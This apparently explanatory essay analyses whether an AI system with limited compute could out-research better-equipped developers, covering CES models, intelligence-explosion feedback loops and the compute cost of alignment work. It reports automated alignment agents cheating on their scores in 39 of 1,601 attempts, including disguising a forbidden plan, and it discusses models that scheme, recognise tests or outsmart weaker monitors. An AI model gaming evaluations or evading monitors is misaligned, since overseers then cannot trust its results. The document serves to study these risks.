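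A shortage of compute also makes such improvements hard to find. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, has described how many ideas look good in small trials and fail in large ones. Other ideas work only at large scale. Training a model to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with a model as weak as GPT-2 (2019), so an AI limited to models of that size might have dropped the idea.

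The evidence for this objection is thin. Gundlach and colleagues had little compute and used no more than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in any experiment, so their figure for 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is a projection across five orders of magnitude. They also didn't test improvements in data or post-training, which may matter more than architecture.

Ho thinks better data explains a large part of recent progress. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, came almost six years after GPT-2, and a gain of 10 times a year would compound to a million-fold over that period. The two architectures don't look different enough to account for that. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and often synthetic text, and they now spend billions of dollars on data. In the year before Ho wrote, capabilities also rose without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain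 if progress comes mainly from scale.

Better data would help an AI with few chips, because the AI can train on text that somebody else paid to produce. But if the best text comes from the largest models, the AI still depends on those models' owners, or on whatever it can extract from the models.

### Catching up is easier than getting ahead

Matching a given level of AI capability gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. An AI system cut off from the large companies could therefore start from weights that were close to the frontier quite recently. The finding doesn't show that anyone could have trained these models at home, because training a model takes far more compute than running it.

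Getting ahead of the current frontier is harder because the leaders use the better methods too. If one developer has 100,000 chips and another has 1,000, a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves the larger developer with the same 100-fold advantage. If the method helps more at larger scales, the gap widens. The leaders also keep adding chips. Spending on the largest training runs grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

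The smaller developer would need methods 100 times as efficient as the larger one's to match its effective compute. That is more than four years of progress at a factor of 3 a year, or two years at a factor of 10, and the smaller developer would have to keep these methods secret. Distillation can't supply this advantage, because it requires an existing teacher model. It may help explain how the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute, but it doesn't explain how o1 itself could have been trained.

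A more capable successor doesn't always need a larger final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop if experiments are included, because OpenAI's annual spending on R&D compute was rising from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion.

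## Can an AI's research labour make up for missing compute?

A developer with a hundredth of a rival's chips needs methods a hundred times as efficient to keep up. An AI system that does research could look for such methods with far more labour than any company has ever employed. Whether that would work depends on how well labour can replace the compute used for experiments.

### Labour, compute and the ceiling

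Economists often describe how two inputs combine with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note for the research organisation of that name. With research labour L and experiment compute K, the function is

Y = [αL<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)K<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

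Y is the pace at which AI software improves, where "software" means everything except the chips, including algorithms and training data. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour counts relative to compute. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other, which is usually expressed as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

If ρ is above 0, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, and adding labour alone raises the pace only towards a ceiling. At 0 the function becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = L<sup>α</sup>K<sup>1−α</sup>, which has no ceiling, though doubling labour alone always less than doubles the pace.

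If L and K are both 1 today, Y is also 1. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, L<sup>−0.2</sup> shrinks to zero as labour grows without limit, and Y approaches 0.5<sup>−5</sup>, which is 32. Even an unlimited number of perfect researchers could make progress only 32 times as fast as today with the same compute. With a tenth of the compute, the limit is 3.2 times, because it is proportional to K.

The same function gives the labour needed to make up for lost compute. With a tenth of the compute and ρ = −0.2, researchers need about 81 times as much labour to maintain the original pace. The table repeats the calculation for other values of ρ, keeping α = 0.5.

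| ρ | σ | Ceiling with all the compute | Ceiling with a tenth of it | Labour needed to keep the original pace with a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | Impossible |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 0.57 | Impossible |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 3.2 | 81 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 102 | 20 times |
| 0 | 1 | None | None | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | None | None | 2.5 times |

If ρ is below about −0.3, no amount of labour can make up for losing nine-tenths of the compute. Small differences in ρ therefore matter a great deal, but nobody knows its value for AI research.

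### AI labour also runs on chips

AI researchers need chips to run, as well as chips for their experiments, so compute limits how much research labour an AI system can have. The table leaves out this limit. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) calculates the number of AI researchers as AK<sub>inf</sub>/c, where A is the quality of the algorithms, K<sub>inf</sub> is the inference compute and c is the compute that one researcher needs.

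Suppose an AI system has a tenth of all the compute and its rival has the rest. Both use equally good models and divide their compute between researchers and experiments in the same proportions. The smaller system then has a tenth of the labour and a tenth of the experiment compute. The CES function has constant returns to scale, so multiplying both inputs by some number multiplies the output by the same number:

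[α(0.1L)<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)(0.1K)<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup> = 0.1Y

For every value of ρ, the smaller system improves its software at a tenth of the pace that all the compute together would allow, and its rival improves nine times as fast as the smaller system. This is our own deduction from the function, not a finding from the literature. If it is right, substitutability affects how fast AI progress can go overall more than it affects which of two AI systems gets ahead.

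The deduction fails if the smaller system has better software. Suppose only its copies become more efficient at research, and it keeps dividing its compute in the same way. To reach the pace of the whole stock, they would have to be about 100 times as efficient if ρ is 0, and about 810 times if ρ is −0.2. Improvements that also reduce the compute each experiment needs would help much more, since a tenfold gain in both researcher and experiment efficiency would be enough. In either case, the advantage lasts only until the rival has the same methods.

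It also fails if a few fast researchers achieve more than many slow ones. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and some steps have to wait for others. In the model from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), 30 times as many AI researchers speed up software progress 2.8 times, while the same researchers thinking 30 times as fast speed it up 5.5 times. With those assumptions, a system with a tenth of the copies and a tenth of the experiment compute, but equally fast copies, would reach about 16 per cent of the full pace instead of 10. It would do better still if its copies ran faster than its rival's.

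Finally, the deduction assumes that each system relies on its own discoveries. Burtsev extends his model of the feedback loop to several developers who learn from one another. He calls a loop self-amplifying if a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and he finds that a group can be self-amplifying even if none of its members would be on their own. In one scenario, three developers who share a lot go from the level he labels general intelligence to the one he labels superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three laboratories that are more secretive take 6.1 years, although they put in 25 per cent more effort. These numbers are illustrative, but scientists ordinarily build on one another's results in the same way. An AI system with few chips might progress mostly on other people's discoveries, as long as those people keep publishing them.

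### One dataset, two opposite answers

The cleanest way to measure ρ would be an experiment in which AI companies gave teams random amounts of labour and compute and compared their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note that it would be expensive. Whitfill and Wu instead tried to infer ρ from the labour and compute that companies had already bought.

Their reasoning is that a company chooses the cheapest mix of people and chips for a given amount of research. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per person. The equation they estimate is

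ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

This baseline version gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. But a company that trains larger models may also need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu tried a version in which the second input is the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models, measured as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

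Over the decade, wages became a smaller share of research spending, and the two versions give different explanations. In the baseline version, companies seem to have replaced people with computation, because the price of a single operation fell steeply compared with wages. The other version uses the price of one near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest models grew so quickly. Companies devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments even as these became more expensive, which suggests that people and experiments complement each other.

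Adding training compute to the equation completely changes the estimate of σ, which shouldn't happen if the baseline is correct. This is a statistical argument for the frontier version, but Whitfill and Wu don't consider it decisive because the baseline has somewhat better data.

The data are poor in both cases. *The Information* reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu apply that ratio to every company in every year. If the ratio is wrong by a constant factor, the estimates are unaffected, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, that could invalidate both. The problem is worse for the frontier version, because a fixed ratio means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, so the estimate can reflect only changes in headcount. The wage data are reliable for DeepMind up to 2023 and for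 OpenAI's early years, but otherwise come partly from job advertisements and salary websites. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff.

Further tests give mixed support to the baseline. σ is 2.30 using only DeepMind's data and 1.49 using only data from 2020 onwards, but it falls to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every test, but a value below 1 would make labour and compute complements. With equal weights, 0.89 would cap progress at roughly 300 times today's pace. That is far above the limit of 32 in the worked example, and the uncertainty is large enough that there may be no cap.

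Their theory shows why it matters which side of 1 the elasticity falls on. They write the improvement in algorithms as

dA/dt = θA<sup>φ</sup>F<sup>λ</sup>

where F is the CES combination of labour and compute, θ is a constant, φ describes whether improvements get harder or easier to find as algorithms advance, and λ allows for researchers getting in each other's way. If σ is above 1, better algorithms can keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips as long as φ + λ is above 1. If σ is below 1, that requires φ alone to be above 1. But then human researchers could have set off the same explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

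### Davidson's case against a tight bottleneck

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. Davidson thinks the shortage of experiment compute is the best objection to it. He quotes Epoch AI's version of the objection, which starts from an estimate that σ is 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI argued that if AI research were similar, an explosion would end before AI software became ten times as efficient. Davidson isn't sure how Epoch AI reached this figure. In his own reconstruction, with ρ = −0.4, software progress could reach at most about six times today's pace.

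Davidson doubts that studies of factories are a good guide. In the Forethought note, he points out that they typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. The studies also tend to cover short periods. Over longer periods, companies find ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs, and estimates of ρ rise towards 0. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could adjust in this way in days or weeks.

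The factory studies also measure the effect of adding workers but not of improving them. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the top one rather than the median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. An AI might design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small ones. Davidson sees no close equivalent in a washing-machine factory to running a smaller experiment. For these reasons he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible. He also argues that AI can progress by several routes, some of which need few experiments, and that researchers can concentrate on whichever suits a surplus of labour.

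Davidson's most direct reply is that the number of experiments can grow even if the supply of compute doesn't. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Sceptics can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that these need more compute as the models grow. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips. If such experiments were essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

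This reply is weaker if much of the measured progress came from scale itself, as Gundlach and colleagues argue. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T<sup>2</sup> until the researchers get more chips, however good their ideas are. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way around this limit. Companies may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for others. An AI with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look for methods that suit small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

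Davidson concludes that ρ, which measures how easily labour can substitute for compute, most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, a shortage of compute makes little difference until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone will multiply effective compute by at least 100,000 in less than a year. These are judgements, and he says further research could change his mind. Even if he is right about ρ, a team that lost 90 per cent of its compute would need between 10 and 81 times as much labour to maintain its pace.

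Researchers seem to expect a smaller loss. According to Forethought, those interviewed for *AI 2027* thought they would progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. The CES function with equal weights gives a loss of about 70 per cent at both ends of Davidson's range, so their guesses imply that the weight on compute should be much less than half. But a researcher who loses compute can still learn from well-equipped colleagues, so the loss would probably be larger for a whole organisation or for an AI working alone.

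### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

An AI system with fixed compute could still progress quickly if each improvement made the next one come sooner. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three quantities to be greater than 1: how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort, how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency.

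The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Past data suggest values of about 1 for how strongly efficiency responds to research effort and 6.5 for how strongly capability responds to efficiency. With those values, the loop sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 per cent. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

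The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, estimates of how much AI helped engineers were not clearly above zero. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is probably too high. Staff productivity also tends to overstate the gain in total research effort, they add, because labour is only one input. They conclude that the loop is getting stronger but isn't self-sustaining yet, though they don't rule out that it will be in the near future.

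This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, and effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent. On the same rough evidence, the loop would then be above the threshold. But research effort may have more than tripled each year, which would raise the threshold.

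Forethought models a later stage, in which AI has replaced every researcher at a company with 30 equally good copies that think 30 times as fast. Research labour would grow 900-fold, but Forethought's median estimate is that software progress would be only 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. It gives a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress would then happen in one year, and a 20 per cent chance that ten years would. These figures assume that ρ is 0, so they leave out the possibility of a hard ceiling.

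More compute might not make the loop of AI building better AI self-sustaining. Burtsev compares the feedback gain from better AI with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. In his simplest model, adding chips or researchers speeds up both, so progress is faster but no more self-amplifying. Compute changes this if it lets more of the AI's ideas reach a successor or shortens the development cycle.

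The time needed to train each generation also limits how fast AI systems can improve their successors. If each improvement leads to one twice as large in the next generation, the effect can double only once per generation, however many AI researchers are at work, and a generation can take months to train. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that more efficient algorithms could make training runs and experiments steadily shorter. But a developer would have to use some of its efficiency gains to finish sooner instead of training a better model, which favours developers with spare chips.

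### Is compute the limit today?

Some coding tasks suggest AI labour is already very effective when a computer can check the result. Anthropic gives its Claude models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. The speed-up rose from about 3 times with an earlier model to about 52 times with a later one. An AI that can do this for its own training code needs fewer chips for the same training run.

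But a large gain on one task can translate into a much smaller gain for the whole training process. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a process with two necessary parts, where AI improves only one. If each part uses half the compute, eliminating the compute used by one would only double overall efficiency. They expect such "growth spurts" to stall once AI has used up the easy gains, unless it also learns to improve the part that limits progress. For instance, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

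METR found a limit of this kind when it measured what AI agents achieve for a given amount of money. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model on which human programmers already compete. Each 1 per cent of speed-up cost roughly $2,500 in human labour. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. That money paid for both the agents and their experiments, so more compute for either would have helped little. The agents' results come from a single run.

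Agents also have trouble with other parts of research. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of recent tests by Anthropic and OpenAI, models generally did better than people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) examines four attempts at autonomous research and finds weaknesses both in choosing ideas and in carrying them out. Four attempts are a small sample, and test problems differ from those that come up in training a real model.

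But judgement may be improving quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of its models' research decisions with those of its human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. This doesn't contradict Trehan and Chopra, because choosing well at one step is easier than completing a whole project.

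Poor judgement and execution may currently limit an AI system working alone more than compute does, at least on open-ended questions. A company can get around this limit by having its researchers choose the questions and reject bad results, which makes its agents' output much more likely to be worth a large experiment. As the agents' judgement improves, they will have more ideas worth testing, and the shortage of chips will matter more.

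## How much compute does alignment work on a successor need?

Whoever trains a successor also has to make its goals match someone's intentions, usually the developer's, and that work competes with capability research for the same chips. Some of it takes half an hour on a single chip, while other parts may have to run throughout the most compute-intensive stages of training.

### What the work consists of

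Training a model on the intended conduct has often needed little compute. The developer collects examples of good answers, or pairs of answers with the better one marked, and fine-tunes the model on them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) mentions roughly 300,000 pairs for Tülu 3, a published recipe for post-training open models, and over 1.4 million for Meta's Llama 2-Chat. If each pair contains 2,000 tokens, training a 100-billion-parameter model for one pass over 300,000 pairs takes about 3.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, which one chip could perform in ten days.

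Behavioural tests use inference compute. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, has one AI invent a scenario and talk to the model under test, while a judge model scores the worst behaviour in the conversation. A five-turn conversation takes very little compute, but finding a flaw that appears only after an agent has worked for days takes far more, especially if the flaw is rare.

Inspecting a model's internal representations can take almost no compute or a prohibitive amount. A small classifier that looks for one pattern, such as a sign of deception, adds little to the compute needed to run the model. But in 2024, Anthropic researchers searched Claude 3 Sonnet for "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and thought that finding all of them would take much more compute than training the model had.

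Researchers also build deliberately flawed models, known as model organisms, to study how a flaw arises and whether their tools detect it. Fine-tuning can plant a flaw with little compute, but researchers have to run long reinforcement learning to learn whether the flaw would develop by itself during such training.

When a model fails its tests, the developer may have to retrain it. The compute this takes depends on how early in training the problem began. A little more fine-tuning may remove an unwanted behavior, but fixing a fault in the pretraining text could require repeating most of the training run.

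### Weights, checkpoints and the right to delay

Most of this work requires access to the successor as well as chips. Anyone who can send prompts to a successor can test its behaviour, but inspecting or retraining it requires the weights. Researchers also benefit from checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saves during training, because they can use them to find when a flaw appeared and restart training from before that point.

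Alignment work also needs someone with the authority to delay training or release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in RL on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also held back its largest planned RL run while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller ones. When a model built to work alone for long periods behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed, the company suspended internal access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and then restored access. An alignment team with ample compute but no control over the schedule could have found the same problems and still been unable to keep the model out of use until they were fixed.

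### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

A study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, published in August 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on what alignment work can achieve with little compute. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to build agents that look for ways to train a specific bad behaviour out of a model. They chose ten alignment failures and, for each, a small open-weight model with plenty of room to improve.

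| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Does harm or acquires things covertly for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
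| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people because of their group | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

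Other agents first surveyed the literature, and then five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. To test a training method, an agent described it in a short paper and submitted the code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent could train the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, an Nvidia chip with the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see the scores and build on one another's code. The rules barred them from using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's behaviour.

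The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark b, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new method closed:

closed(b) = (score<sub>b</sub> − baseline<sub>b</sub>) / (1 − baseline<sub>b</sub>)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method also had to pass a check on general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following.

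The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The highest-scoring method for each failure also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing reduced the bad behaviour in almost all the Petri audits and still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

This took very little training compute. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure, so training took about 75 chip-hours. At the speed assumed for Grok 4, that is about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or a five-millionth of Grok 4's training compute. Evaluating the trained models and running the agents took more compute, but an agent cost only about $4 an hour, so running five for two full days would cost less than $1,000.

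For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people $150 an hour to propose their own methods. All had worked in AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

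The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people never saw how their ideas scored and couldn't revise them, while the agents could try again about 150 times. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winning idea look better than it is. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas. The result is stronger evidence for the value of cheap repeated trials than for Claude having better ideas than people.

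The successful methods also made models worse at following instructions. In the blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. These methods passed the capability check because it had too few test questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

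Chen and colleagues also confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of them, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents used training data that imitated the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the reported methods came from these attempts, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Do small models stand in for frontier successors?

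A method that works on a model with two billion parameters may fail on one hundreds of times larger. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two larger searches, with 12 agents working for a week on a 32-billion-parameter model and another 12 on a 72-billion-parameter one. In both searches, the agents reduced all ten failures together.

A later experiment was closer to the real task of aligning a successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally gives a model before release. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best had only about 2,400 examples and brought the checkpoint's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model.

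This is the best evidence that alignment training for a frontier successor can take little compute. But Sonnet 5 needed Anthropic's checkpoint, which had already taken an enormous amount of compute to train, and it worked on that checkpoint directly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that researchers could develop a method on small models and rely on it at the frontier. The score also covers only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

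Other failures may not appear in small models. Chen and colleagues excluded benchmarks on which a model scored close to zero, because the model might lack the ability being tested. They also didn't check whether their improvements survive extensive RL on other tasks. This is a serious gap for a frontier successor, because a developer may train it with RL for months, and that training could bring back the behaviour that an earlier stage removed.

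*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with testing in general. Researchers can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models less capable than people. These models are often easy to catch because they write down what they intend to do or deceive people in obvious ways. A more capable successor may do neither. Small models are useful for ruling out bad methods with little compute, but a method's success on them is much weaker evidence that it will work on a system that can recognise a test.

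### The case that alignment needs less compute

If most alignment research resembles Chen and colleagues' experiments, automation could speed it up more than it speeds up capability research, because a shortage of chips would limit alignment research later in a surge of AI labour. Few safety experiments come close to the scale of a frontier training run, and some theoretical work needs no experiments.

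Suppose ρ in the CES function is −0.2, and automation multiplies research labour by 1,000 while experiment compute stays fixed. With equal weights on labour and compute, research becomes about 10 times as fast. If labour has 90 per cent of the weight, research becomes about 270 times as fast. If a company kept giving alignment the same small share of its resources, alignment might then keep pace, or even pull ahead.

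Nobody has measured these weights for alignment research, and the 90 per cent is only an illustration. AIs that do research also need chips to run on, so the company would still have to assign some to alignment. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities when the failures are harder to observe. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, whereas studying a failure that emerges over days of work would require many long runs.

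Compute may also matter less than the kind of feedback researchers get. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that researchers learn by trying something, observing the outcome and adjusting. In capability research the outcome is usually a test score, but in alignment the most important outcome is whether a powerful system causes harm when it has the chance, and giving it that chance in order to find out could be disastrous.

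### The case for alignment at the scale of frontier RL

Stephen McAleer, an AI safety researcher, thinks alignment methods must use more compute as RL uses more. Noam Brown of OpenAI presented McAleer's case on his behalf in the talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control* (Brown, 2025), and added his own disagreements. Brown explains that developers used to pretrain a model and then align it with a modest amount of further training. McAleer argues that long RL training produces systems that are more capable, more focused on goals and harder to align.

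On this view, a small amount of alignment training after RL wouldn't be enough, because a capable model might recognize the alignment exercises, behave well in them and carry on as before in real work. McAleer also doubts that small, trusted models can monitor much stronger ones, because he expects the stronger models to outsmart them eventually.

McAleer proposes doing the alignment work during RL. One model, the discriminator, learns to tell honest attempts at a task from attempts that cheat, while another learns to produce cheating attempts that the discriminator mistakes for honest ones. Both train with large amounts of compute. The developer then uses the discriminator to grade the successor throughout RL and to monitor it afterwards. This works only for tasks where the developer can establish whether an attempt cheated. For other tasks, the proposal relies on the discriminator's skill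 carrying over, or on methods such as debate, in which two AIs argue and a judge decides.

Brown agrees that more capable systems make alignment harder and that a little training at the end won't be enough. But he thinks RL amplifies familiar problems such as reward hacking rather than creating a fundamentally different one. He is also more hopeful about weak monitors, because checking another model's work is easier than doing it.

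OpenAI's current practice supports parts of both positions. For RL on its most capable models, OpenAI now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of training. Its monitoring begins with classifiers that use little compute, as Brown's view would suggest. These examine the model's internal activity at every token, and suspicious cases go to automated investigators that use much more compute. The whole system uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitors.

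RL consists largely of inference, so monitoring it could take significant compute. If a model spends four-fifths of its RL time generating attempts, as in the CantoneseLLM project, monitoring all of them at OpenAI's rate would add about 16 per cent to the run's compute. For a run on 100,000 chips, that is equivalent to 16,000 more. But the overhead varies widely between workloads, and OpenAI treats monitoring and alignment as separate safeguards, so the figure doesn't measure how much compute alignment itself needs.

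Alignment methods that can use more compute may still be useful with less. *The Sweet Lesson*, an essay on AI safety research, argues that safety methods should become more reliable as developers put more compute into them. Debate could run for longer, and interpretability tools could explain the most important parts of a model first and continue as far as the compute budget allows. One reader added that during training, a model takes longer to learn how to fool the model that scores its answers when the scoring model is larger. An AI with few chips could still use these methods, but would get less assurance from them than a rival with more.

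### Cheap labour still leaves somebody to judge the results

Even with enough chips and AI researchers, a developer has to decide whether the evidence shows that a successor is safe. Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue that automating alignment work could produce a convincing but badly wrong answer. They set aside possible sabotage by the AI researchers because they think the problem arises without it.

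Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of systems in which Agent N does the research on aligning Agent N+1. At each step, the researchers must estimate the probability that the next agent is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. They can't measure this directly, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and deliberately flawed models. Bowkis and colleagues call deciding how much these substitutes reveal about the real system a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, because it has no clear criteria for success and human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

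Combining the evidence is just as hard. Suppose ten studies each find no scheming, and each has a 30 per cent chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But suppose all ten rest on the same assumption about how AI systems work, and would all fail if it were false. If the assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten miss scheming is at least 10 per cent. More studies that rest on the same assumption wouldn't bring that chance below 10 per cent.

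Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to make them worse. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for, such as choosing a file name that reveals the test to the model being tested. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same errors. They also produce so much work that reviewers may have to rush.

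In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but alignment researchers may not get that chance if a mistake leads a developer to deploy a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, neither of which is ready. Developers could train automated researchers on tasks that people can check and learn to predict when that skill carries over to tasks that people can't check. Or they could break a hard judgement into easier ones, although existing methods don't handle correlated evidence well.

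The two studies are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about the others, and they don't claim that their results extend to research that is hard to supervise. Compute and labour seem to help a lot when a failure is known and has a good test. If the failure is unknown, an AI system could use a huge number of chips just to improve the wrong score. The agents' methods also aren't specific to the developer's intentions, since an AI that wanted to align a successor to itself could use them with different tests.

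### What developers have given to safety

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the company never made clear whether this meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or very little until the fourth year.

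Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20 per cent. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for extra chips, which held back its more ambitious projects. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which still had about 25 people. The company didn't respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only about 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware.

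The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Epoch AI estimates that the company's data-centre capacity tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, 20 per cent of the 2023 stock would be about 2 per cent of the stock two years later.

No large developer appears to have published the share of its compute that goes to safety in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI's 20 per cent figure for monitoring doesn't give that share, because the company hasn't revealed how much of its total compute it monitors (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*).

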